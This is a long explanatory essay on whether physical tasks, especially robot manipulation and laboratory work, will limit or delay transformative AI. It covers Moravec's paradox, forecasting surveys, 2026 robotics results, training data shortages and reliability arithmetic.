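# Physical work as a limit on transformative AI: robotics and laboratory biology

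## What the doubters claim, and what would count as transformative

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The systems that have advanced fastest in recent years work on text, code and images, and run in data centres. Much economic and scientific output still depends on people and machines that lift, cut, pour, weld and repair. Some forecasters conclude that this physical work, above all in robotics and laboratory biology, will keep the effects of AI well below the scale of the industrial revolution or delay them for decades. Others reply that AI that can do research would remove the obstacle.

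### Cognitive and physical tasks

Here, a cognitive task is work that a person could do entirely through a computer, and a physical task is work that requires sensing, moving or changing material things on the spot. Matthew Barnett drew nearly the same distinction for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, when he asked what would happen if AI automated only the work that people can do from home with a computer and an internet connection. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the job tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and about 34% were classed as remote. Most jobs mix remote tasks with others. Only 18% of occupations had all of their three most important tasks classed as remote, and only 13% had all of their top five.

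A surgeon, for example, could read scans, weigh risks and plan the operation at a screen, but the cutting and stitching happen at the operating table. Driving takes hardly any strength, but it counts as physical here because the driver has to perceive a particular road and move a particular vehicle along it. Automating a physical task does not always require a better machine. For self-driving, cars already existed, and engineers needed software that could perceive the road and decide what to do.

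A remote crane operator is harder to classify. She does her whole job through a screen, so her task is cognitive by the definition, even though it moves steel. It counts as cognitive only because somebody has already fitted the crane with cameras, motors and a data link. If engineers equipped enough other machines in the same way, a good deal of physical work could be done at a screen, so the boundary between cognitive and physical work depends on the equipment in place. A cognitive task isn't necessarily easy for AI, since steering a swinging load in real time takes different skills from drafting a contract. Some tasks become cognitive only because people accept a slightly different product. Barnett's example is the doctor who saw patients by video during the pandemic, possibly with some loss in the quality of care that GDP figures missed.

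The doubters' argument is mostly that fast cognitive work has to wait for slow physical work. A biologist does cognitive work when she plans an experiment, but her plan depends on the result of the previous one, which someone had to run with real cells and liquids. An AI system that planned a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the culture to grow.

### Three measures of transformation

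The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, wrote that most readers took this to mean a much smaller change than intended. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. This comparison establishes roughly how large a transformative change would be, but not how to recognise one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a "comparable"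 change would consist of.

Economists tend to measure transformation by economic growth. Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, did so in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient in 2023. They note that trend growth in GDP per person in the world's leading economies has never exceeded 3% a year. AI that raised productivity as the internet did would not push growth above that rate. They would count AI as transformative if growth passed 3% and kept accelerating.

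Another measure is the speed of scientific progress, meaning how many years of discovery at the old pace fit into one year at the new. The result depends on the field, since mathematics, which needs no laboratory work, could speed up tenfold while drug development barely changed.

The most demanding measure is whether AI could do without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed it in January 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She imagines that every human suddenly dies, and asks whether the AI systems could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely. With hardware like today's, they would have to operate robots that repair the power grid, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings to house the chips. Cotra calls a population of AI systems "self-sufficient" if it could do this.

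In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra added a scale for measuring progress toward that point, based on what would happen to a sector's output if all the people left. She writes that output in every major sector would fall to zero today, as it would have at any time in the past. "Adequacy" is the point at which AI could first produce any output without people. At "parity", removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output.

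The same world can count as transformative by one of these measures and not by another. Suppose robots did 99% of the work in every mine, factory and power plant, and people did the last 1%. Output could be enormous. But if the last 1% included anything the AI systems could not do without, they might be no nearer to surviving alone, which is Cotra's test, than they are now.

### The argument and its early statement

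The doubters' case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will automate physical tasks much later than cognitive ones.
2. Physical tasks are essential to the output in question, whether that is GDP, scientific results or more AI.
3. Neither people working under AI direction nor a way round the task can fill the gap.
4. So the transformative impact of AI will be limited or delayed.

Ramani and Wang gave an early and full version of the doubters' argument. They build on the economist William Baumol, who noted in the 1960s that when productivity grows unevenly, the weakest sector can hold back the whole economy. They imagine an economy that makes only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy perhaps doubles in size.

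A figure like that follows if people want the two products in fixed proportion and each takes half of all labour. When writing becomes 100 times faster, the labour needed for one unit of output falls from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.505, or about 1.98. If writing took no time, the factor would be 2. Construction is the bottleneck, or weak link, meaning a task whose scarcity limits total output however abundant the other tasks become. This limit depends on the fixed proportion, and it would be higher if people were happy to take more think-pieces in place of a building. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one product can replace another in this way.

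Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research. They imagine an innovation process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI takes over the summaries, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones for the point that automating most of the steps towards new ideas has very different effects from automating all of them. They also quote Matt Clancy, who goes further and says there is no acceleration at all if some step remains with people. The laboratory with automated summaries still gets a one-off improvement, like the doubling above, but each round of discovery doesn't make the next one faster.

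They observed that fine motor control had lagged far behind language models. They thought it highly unlikely that growth could greatly accelerate without progress there, given how much of housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport is physical. Their case was wider than the one examined here, and included regulation, the social character of many jobs, and tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but have not written down.

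Some of this evidence is out of date. Ramani and Wang found it telling that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They also approvingly quoted a claim that engineers had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers. By the time of Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who expects robotics to move slowly, granted that the driverless-taxi company Waymo basically had working technology. He still thought it would need years to replace most taxis. The bottleneck argument holds without these examples, but the list of bottlenecks is getting shorter.

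Each premise can also fail on its own. The expectation that physical tasks will be automated last relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard, and that the reverse is true for people. Even if that holds, people can keep doing some kinds of work without that work limiting growth. Fortune (2026) reported on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which hospitality and live performance remain with people because they are costly to replicate with computing power and growth doesn't depend on them. A doubter therefore has to show that a particular physical task is both essential and still unautomated.

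Lee accepts that people with cameras and earpieces could in theory carry out an AI system's instructions a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. He also suggests that cheap robots with poor hands might manage most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. This would make the tasks easier without improving the robots' hands.

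### Limited or delayed

The premises support a delay much better than they support a permanent limit. If machines can write before they can build, the ceiling in the two-product economy lasts only until they can build. A permanent limit requires the stronger claim that some essential physical task can never be automated, or that the machines for it will never become cheap and durable enough to use.

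The disagreement over self-sufficient AI is mostly about when it will arrive. Lee, a sceptic, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Even the fastest forecasts include some delay. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, he expects superintelligent AI to be limited at first by its inability to act directly on the physical world, and then to create a robot economy in months.

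Even if physical work limits what AI can do, AI could still increase output enormously. Barnett calculated for Epoch AI that automating remote work alone would double US GDP on his pessimistic assumptions and multiply it more than tenfold on his optimistic ones, which he considers more likely. The date of a transformation also depends on whether one counts from when its effects arrive or from when they become all but inevitable. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. Someone who uses the earlier date can expect a long wait for robots and still call much earlier AI transformative. But for someone planning over the next ten years, a fifty-year delay has the same practical effect as a permanent limit.

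### The reply, and cognitive AI in late 2026

The reply to the doubters is that AI research needs no robots, so automating it would turn thousands of AI researchers into millions and soon produce far more capable systems. Carl Shulman argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that those systems would then work out how to control robots, and industry would rush to build billions of them. Ramani and Wang had already considered this reply in 2023 and thought it a narrow path, because many of the same hurdles make it hard to automate AI research.

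As cognitive automation advances, a larger share of the remaining work is physical. In the two-product economy, construction takes up two-thirds of all labour when writing becomes twice as fast, and 99% when it becomes a hundred times as fast.

By late 2026 the gains were large but uneven. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, where human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and less than a year later Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) tested the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. The models scored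 65% on average, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial there. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the figure. There are also reasons to discount the test scores. Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) points out that freelance-style tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Naam's *The Most Important Charts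 in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the best-known forecasts imply.

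## Moravec's paradox as evidence about which tasks come last

The doubters' first premise, about the order of automation, rests largely on Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

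Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the brain embody what he called a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, we see and move so well that we don't notice how difficult it is, and reasoning feels hard only because we are still bad at it. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes this explanation at length before attacking it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) restates Moravec's point with chess, arguing that playing far better than people do isn't a hard computation, but that people can't do it, just as they can't navigate by echolocation.

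If Moravec was right, one could forecast the order of automation from how long natural selection has acted on each human skill. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds an economic growth model on this idea.

### Erdil's version

A skill's evolutionary age alone does not always predict how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Ege Erdil raises this problem in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), an essay for Epoch AI, and tries to fix the theory.

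Erdil first argues that evolution cannot pass on the strength of every connection in the brain, because the genome is too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. (At two bits per base pair it would be 750 megabytes, which is still far too small.) Genes can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest.

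Erdil then compares the brain with AI systems, attributing differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Over the billion or so seconds before the age of 30, that comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems in 2024 already matched or exceeded this total and learned from much more data, but people still did many things better. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for those things.

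Evolution would have produced such algorithms only for skills that are old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but general reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but an animal gains little by communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly.

Erdil suggests using variation among people as a proxy for past selection, which nobody can observe directly. Strong selection should leave people much alike. Nobody's genes make their metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. So a wide gap between the median and the best performers, among people with equal training, is a sign that AI will take over the task early. He thinks we misjudge difficulty because we consider a task easy when everyone does it about equally well.

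On this basis, Erdil expects AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, including AI research. He expects the same of software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and digital images, and large parts of senior management. He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their jobs demand complex perception and movement. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he does not think their jobs make these demands, so working in person does not by itself protect a job.

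Erdil calls this picture speculative, says it has less evidence behind it than he would like, and treats the spread of human performance as one signal among many. The theory also assumes that evolution could keep improving sight and movement for a very long time, instead of reaching a good design early and stopping. He believes this partly because AI does poorly at some tasks, which is what the theory is meant to explain, and he admits that this reason isn't decisive. The spread of human performance is also hard to use as a proxy. Nearly everyone has practised walking and grasping since infancy, which may be why adults perform alike. People's physical skill differs enormously where practice differs, as with the violin.

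### Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote the *Fact checking* essay, doubts that there is a pattern to explain. To test the paradox, someone would have to take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Narayanan says that nobody has done this. AI researchers generalise from the tasks that interest them, and he argues that these come from only two of the four possible groups:

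| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

Programmers solve thousands of problems like tic-tac-toe without anyone remarking on it. Few serious researchers try to predict stock prices, because they expect to get nowhere. Researchers do work on football, because human players show that it can be done, and on web search, because it is so useful.

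Selective discussion of tasks could create a strong but false impression that what is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. Suppose 400 tasks are split evenly among the table's four cells, so that difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. Researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are hard for only one side, but only ten that are easy for both and ten that are hard for both. Of the 110 tasks they discuss that are easy for people, 100 (91%) are hard for AI. Of the 110 that are hard for people, only 10 (9%) are hard for AI.

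This weakens the doubters' premise less than it weakens the popular slogan that whatever is hard for us is easy for machines. The doubters need only the narrower claim that tasks demanding perception and dexterity will be automated late. Erdil doesn't accept the slogan either, and he explicitly rejects the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. But the same selection affects how people judge physical work. Conveyor belts and dishwashers have done physical tasks for decades, yet hardly anyone counts them when discussing what is hard for robots. The doubters' claim remains plausible only for physical tasks in which the objects or surroundings keep changing.

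Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that planned how to stack blocks. Such programs do well in closed domains, where the rules are complete, but fail in most real situations. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox also class as hard for AI. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and Narayanan suspects that it can't be learned without that foundation. There may also be no single general skill of reasoning. AI became good at chess because it could get immediate, accurate feedback on every game, but nobody can give it feedback like that on millions of legal arguments. In medicine, AI is limited by the current state of human knowledge.

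If Narayanan is right, the optimists' reply to the doubters is weaker, because it depends on AI automating research. But his view gives the doubters little support, because he also thinks the paradox gives people false comfort about robotics, where a breakthrough could come at any time.

### The paradox in particular cases

Chess fits the paradox best. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, notes that the computers that beat the world champions at chess and later at Go still needed a person to move the pieces. But chess is a closed domain of the kind Narayanan describes, so machines' success at it is little evidence of how they would do in law or biology.

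The paradox held for image recognition for decades, and vision was a standard example of it. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person can until the 2010s. The paradox stopped holding for image recognition around 2012, when deep learning running on graphics chips sharply improved object recognition. The main scientific ideas predated *Mind Children*, so much of the solution already existed when Moravec was writing, though he had no way of knowing it.

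Vision also came earlier than Moravec's paradox would predict. Computers recognised objects well about a decade before they wrote fluent English, although sight is far older than language and natural selection has optimised it much more. The most likely reason is that computers could learn from huge numbers of labelled photographs. Erdil's theory can accommodate this, because he also expects tasks with abundant data to be automated early. But if data can reverse the order, a skill's evolutionary history is a less useful guide to when it will be automated.

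Driving is hard to classify under Moravec's paradox. People drive with very old perceptual skills, but the car is a recent invention, and a driver has to perceive a great deal while controlling little more than speed and direction. Driverless cars and trucks are already on public roads, as Narayanan observes, which suggests that perception combined with simple movements is easier to automate than perception combined with skilled hands. The paradox also appears within physical work. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many robots still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water, even though some can do backflips.

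Laundry and original mathematics allow a better comparison because AI researchers have forecast when AI will manage each. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, about 30 of whom answered on each of these two tasks. The median forecast was 5.6 years for a robot that folded laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, and 43.4 years for AI that routinely proved theorems fit for top mathematics journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from 2023. Its respondents expected laundry folding within ten years, the wiring of a new house in 17, publishable theorems in 22, and the solution of a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. Both groups expected the physical tasks to come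 first, the reverse of the order the paradox implies.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven questions, known as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one of them. The proof shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the announcement was controversial. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but they had learned very little from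 its 166 dense pages, and human mathematicians had been getting close to solving the problem themselves. One such proof falls short of routinely producing publishable theorems, but only three years earlier researchers had estimated that a result of this kind was 27 years away.

Robots have learned to do laundry more slowly than the 2016 group expected. In December 2025, a Physical Intelligence robot folded an inside-out T-shirt and turned a sock inside out, but it couldn't hang up an inside-out dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Across a set of household tasks, the robot succeeded 52% of the time on average, and the company described its performance as often inconsistent, which falls short of what a clothing shop would require of an employee.

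The paradox therefore ordered laundry and mathematics better than the experts did. But Narayanan's account fits the mathematics just as well, since a proof is one of the few products of research that a computer can check. Robots also progressed on the household tasks faster than Benjie Holson, the roboticist who chose them, had expected. He had picked tasks meant to be beyond robots that have simple grippers and rely on cameras alone. Such robots did almost all of them within three months, and Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" them.

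Most of the tasks took under nine hours of new training data each, although the robot's underlying model had already been trained on a lot of other robot data. A comparison model without that earlier training completed none of them. Physical Intelligence concludes that the paradox is about scarce data, because the web is full of text but nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan. The company's business is based on this idea, so its endorsement is weaker evidence than its results. By contrast, Michael Posa (2025) says in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots still can't match a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between abstract AI and robotics is widening. If the shortage of data is the main cause, the gap could start to close as soon as someone collects enough data, however old the human skill is.

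### Attempts at a test

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have run the test Narayanan describes. Schaal (2025) came closest, in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*. He had three AI models score more than 19,000 job tasks from the O*NET database on four criteria taken from Erdil: how much human performance varies, how much data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and how large an advantage the brain's algorithms have. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

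The sample is broad enough to avoid the selection problem, but the scores are predictions, not measurements of how well AI does the tasks. Schaal assumed that Erdil's criteria determine what AI can automate and worked out which jobs would then be exposed. He acknowledges that the examples in his prompts may have nudged the models towards the expected answer. His index correlates at 0.72 with an earlier one that rated how far language models could speed up each task, which shows that the two sets of ratings agree about which jobs look exposed. It correlates negatively with three indices from before large language models, so forecasts of this kind have already been overturned once.

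One section of *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025) is headed as a test of the paradox, but it supports the paradox with hand-picked examples such as surgery, plumbing and competitive sport, along with industry reports. Narayanan objects to this kind of selection.

A proper test could draw tasks at random from Schaal's list, measure their difficulty for humans by training time or by the spread between workers, and then have AI systems and robots attempt them. Until someone does this, the paradox describes much of the history of AI fairly well but is only weak evidence that the pattern will continue. If all we know is that one task needs skilled hands in a cluttered room and another produces text a computer can check, we should expect AI to manage the second first. We should readily give up that expectation if robot trials start to show otherwise.

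Moravec's paradox can't be used to predict when physical tasks will be automated. Even if the skills that evolved over the longest periods are the hardest to automate, there is no way to convert millions of years of evolution into years of engineering. Computer vision remained difficult for decades and then improved dramatically within a year or two. The paradox gives doubters some reason to expect physical tasks to be automated later than other tasks, but it doesn't support their premise that the delay will be long.

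## Why handling objects is hard for robots, and how well they did it in 2026

Moravec's paradox gives no dates, so estimating how long the delay will last requires looking at what robots can do and why they fail. Their main difficulty is now manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects with a hand or gripper. Many can already move around well enough to be useful, as robotaxis carry passengers, wheeled carts cross hospitals and underwater drones inspect pipelines. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room without failing, but not when reaching for a glass, where it also has to control the force of its grip.

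Most industrial robots avoid the problem by repeating one programmed movement on parts that always arrive in the same place. Rivière and Denain considered only robots that perceive and decide for themselves, and ranked tasks by how close robots were to doing them in everyday use. In February 2026, warehouse picking was the only manipulation task on their list in full commercial use, and roboticists they interviewed put its reliability above 99%. Robots could fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom under laboratory conditions. They could do only some of the steps in cooking a simple meal or assembling IKEA furniture. The closest thing to a furniture-building robot positioned planks of a single type while a person drove in all the screws.

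### How a robot learns a movement

Many of the leading manipulation robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from the web what a mug looks like and what "put the mug in the sink" means. Google DeepMind trained its RT-2 model on web data and robot recordings together. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), this let the robot follow instructions that its robot data didn't cover.

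Web data contains no robot movements, so developers have to collect those separately. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. This requires an operator's time and the use of a robot. A cheaper method is to give people a hand-held gripper with a camera attached, which records the same kind of movement without a robot. Video from cameras that people wear while they do chores is cheaper still, but it shows human hands and contains no robot commands.

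The network then learns by imitation. Each training example pairs an image and an instruction with the next H movements the demonstrator made, a₁, a₂, …, a_H. Training adjusts the network to bring its predicted movements as close as possible to the recorded ones. H is small, so each predicted sequence, called an action chunk, covers only part of a task. When the robot runs, it carries out part of a chunk, takes new images and predicts again. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) used a Physical Intelligence model called π0.5, which proposed 50 steps at a time, and let the robot carry out at most 15 before taking new images.

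Long chunks give smooth movement, but the robot is slow to react if something slips. It reacts sooner with short chunks, but successive chunks may not join up. In *Scaling Helix*, the humanoid robot company Figure also gives the network the robot's recent positions, so that it can replan often and still continue the movement smoothly. Figure's *Helix* splits the work between two networks, a slow one that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one that adjusts the movement 200 times a second.

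When a robot learns by imitation, small errors can grow. If the hand drifts slightly from the demonstrated path, the cameras show a situation that no demonstrator was in, so the next prediction is less accurate and the drift increases. Reinforcement learning can correct this by having the robot attempt the task many times and making the movements from successful attempts more likely. ByteDance's GR-RL, a system trained partly in this way, threaded laces through a shoe's eyelets with an 83% success rate but was about five times slower than a person.

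Broad training seems worthwhile. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, covering 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a broadly trained model matched or beat models trained on a single task on nearly every task. The approach still faces obstacles in touch, data and reliability.

### Touch

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted that today's humanoid robots would not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions of dollars or more being spent on this kind of training. His main objection, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, is that companies train robots on how hands look as they work, while much of the skill depends on touch.

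A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors. When the physiologist Roland Johansson's laboratory numbed a volunteer's fingertips, lighting a match took several times as long, even though the volunteer could still see. Engineers had spent decades learning to record sound and pictures before neural networks could recognise speech and objects. They have no comparable tradition of recording touch, so Brooks doesn't expect more video to solve the problem. He calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

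One reply is that sight can stand in for touch. For more than two decades, surgeons operated with da Vinci robots that gave no force feedback, and judged the pull on a thread by watching the tissue. A Physical Intelligence robot has put a key in a lock and turned it, which the person who set the challenge called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". But Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. The robot was also about five times slower than a person.

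Robots can also have touch sensors. Figure added force readings to its network's inputs. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later robot, with touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, that could pick out individual pills. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that the fingertip sensors respond to about three grams and that Figure gave no error rates for its dishwasher demonstration.

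Some recent failures look like the ones Brooks would predict. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as the controller of simulated and real robots. When a simulated robot had to hang up a mug, the model wrongly concluded that the mug was hanging because the handle and peg overlapped in the camera image. In later attempts, it treated the closing of the fingers as a grip on the mug when they had touched nothing. A sense of touch would have shown immediately whether the mug was hanging and whether the fingers held it. On real robots, the model failed all 11 attempts at inserting a plug.

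Yet the Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Those connectors hang on flexible cables, which are especially hard for robots to handle. If the claim is right, robots can learn at least some delicate contact tasks well enough for a factory. Brooks's argument is stronger for fine finger work with unfamiliar objects. Adding sensors is only a first step toward that kind of work, because nobody has a large collection of touch recordings to train on.

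### Data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and the warehouse robot company Ambi Robotics, estimates the shortage of robot data by comparing it with the text and images used to train large vision-language models (Goldberg 2025, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*). According to the abstract of his talk at NYU, the web data comes to about 100,000 years when words and images are converted into time at standard rates.

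Robot developers have far less training data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, or about 11 years. *RoboJEPA* (2026) mentions a Dyna Robotics model trained on a million hours of human and robot video, or about 114 years. Figure is collecting data faster than either company. Alexander Levi reports in Kommersant's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that more than 86,000 people a week film their everyday activities for Figure's dataset, Index, which grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Index gains about 2,100 years of video a year and would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years.

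This doesn't mean that robots need half a century, because years of reading and years of video aren't equivalent, and a robot that already knows from the web what a towel is has less left to learn. Physical Intelligence tested how much each kind of data contributes by training versions of π0.5 that left out one kind at a time. In situations unlike those in training, the full model followed instructions 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the version without web data and 33% for the version without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes. The model had only about 400 hours of recordings from the mobile robots that the company used in the test, so most of what it needed came from other machines and from the web.

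Simulation can give robots almost unlimited practice, and the company SkildAI relies on it heavily. Simulation works better for walking and driving than for handling objects, because small errors in how a simulator models friction or contact can determine whether a grasp succeeds. According to the Joint Research Team, simulators have so far predicted real results for short tabletop tasks but not for long household ones.

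The strongest evidence for training on human video comes from Figure. In September 2026, the company tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them, but they had trained on all three tasks elsewhere. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that to pass the tidying task, a robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, at no more than a minute per toy. To pass the towel task, it had to fold each towel within three minutes with its corners no more than an inch apart. Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention as a failure.

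The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure trained a second model with the same design and task data but without Index, and it succeeded in 9% of trials. Graders did not know which model they were watching. With 420 trials, chance could shift the main result by about five percentage points either way, so the human video almost certainly improved the success rate. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), success rose predictably as Figure added video, and Helix 2.5, with half the task data, did as well in the unfamiliar homes as its predecessor had at a single site where it had trained.

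Figure chose the tasks and ran the trials, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed the results. Still, the rules were strict, and a company that only wanted to impress would be unlikely to publish a 44% failure rate. The result counts against the strong form of Goldberg's worry, because useful learning began with much less than 100,000 years of video.

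More video will not necessarily bring near-perfect performance. *The Curse of Precision* treats improving breadth, the ability to cope with new rooms and objects, and improving depth, the precision of the movement itself, as largely separate problems. Researchers have found that success in new environments follows a power law in the number of training environments, so each doubling of that number cuts failures by a fixed proportion. If each doubling removed a fifth of the failures, cutting them to a tenth would take just over ten doublings, or more than a thousand times as many environments. Robots also remain sensitive to changes that people would barely notice. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that moving the camera, or changing where the robot and the objects start, usually hurts their performance more than new lighting or a new background.

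Goldberg proposes engineering robots by conventional methods until they can do a paying job, then collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics sells such machines. But customers will buy a robot only if it is already fairly reliable.

### Reliability

A robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time can still fail often at long tasks, and most useful work is a chain of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

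| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much more reliable household robots need to become. If every Helix 2.5 trial had consisted of 15 equally hard steps, a 56% success rate would imply about 96% success per step, or one failure in 26 steps. To complete 99% of such tasks, a robot could fail only about once in 1,500 steps.

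The calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose it detects every failed step and gets one more attempt, again with a 98% chance of success. It then fails a step only 0.04% of the time and completes a 20-step task about 99% of the time, instead of 67%.

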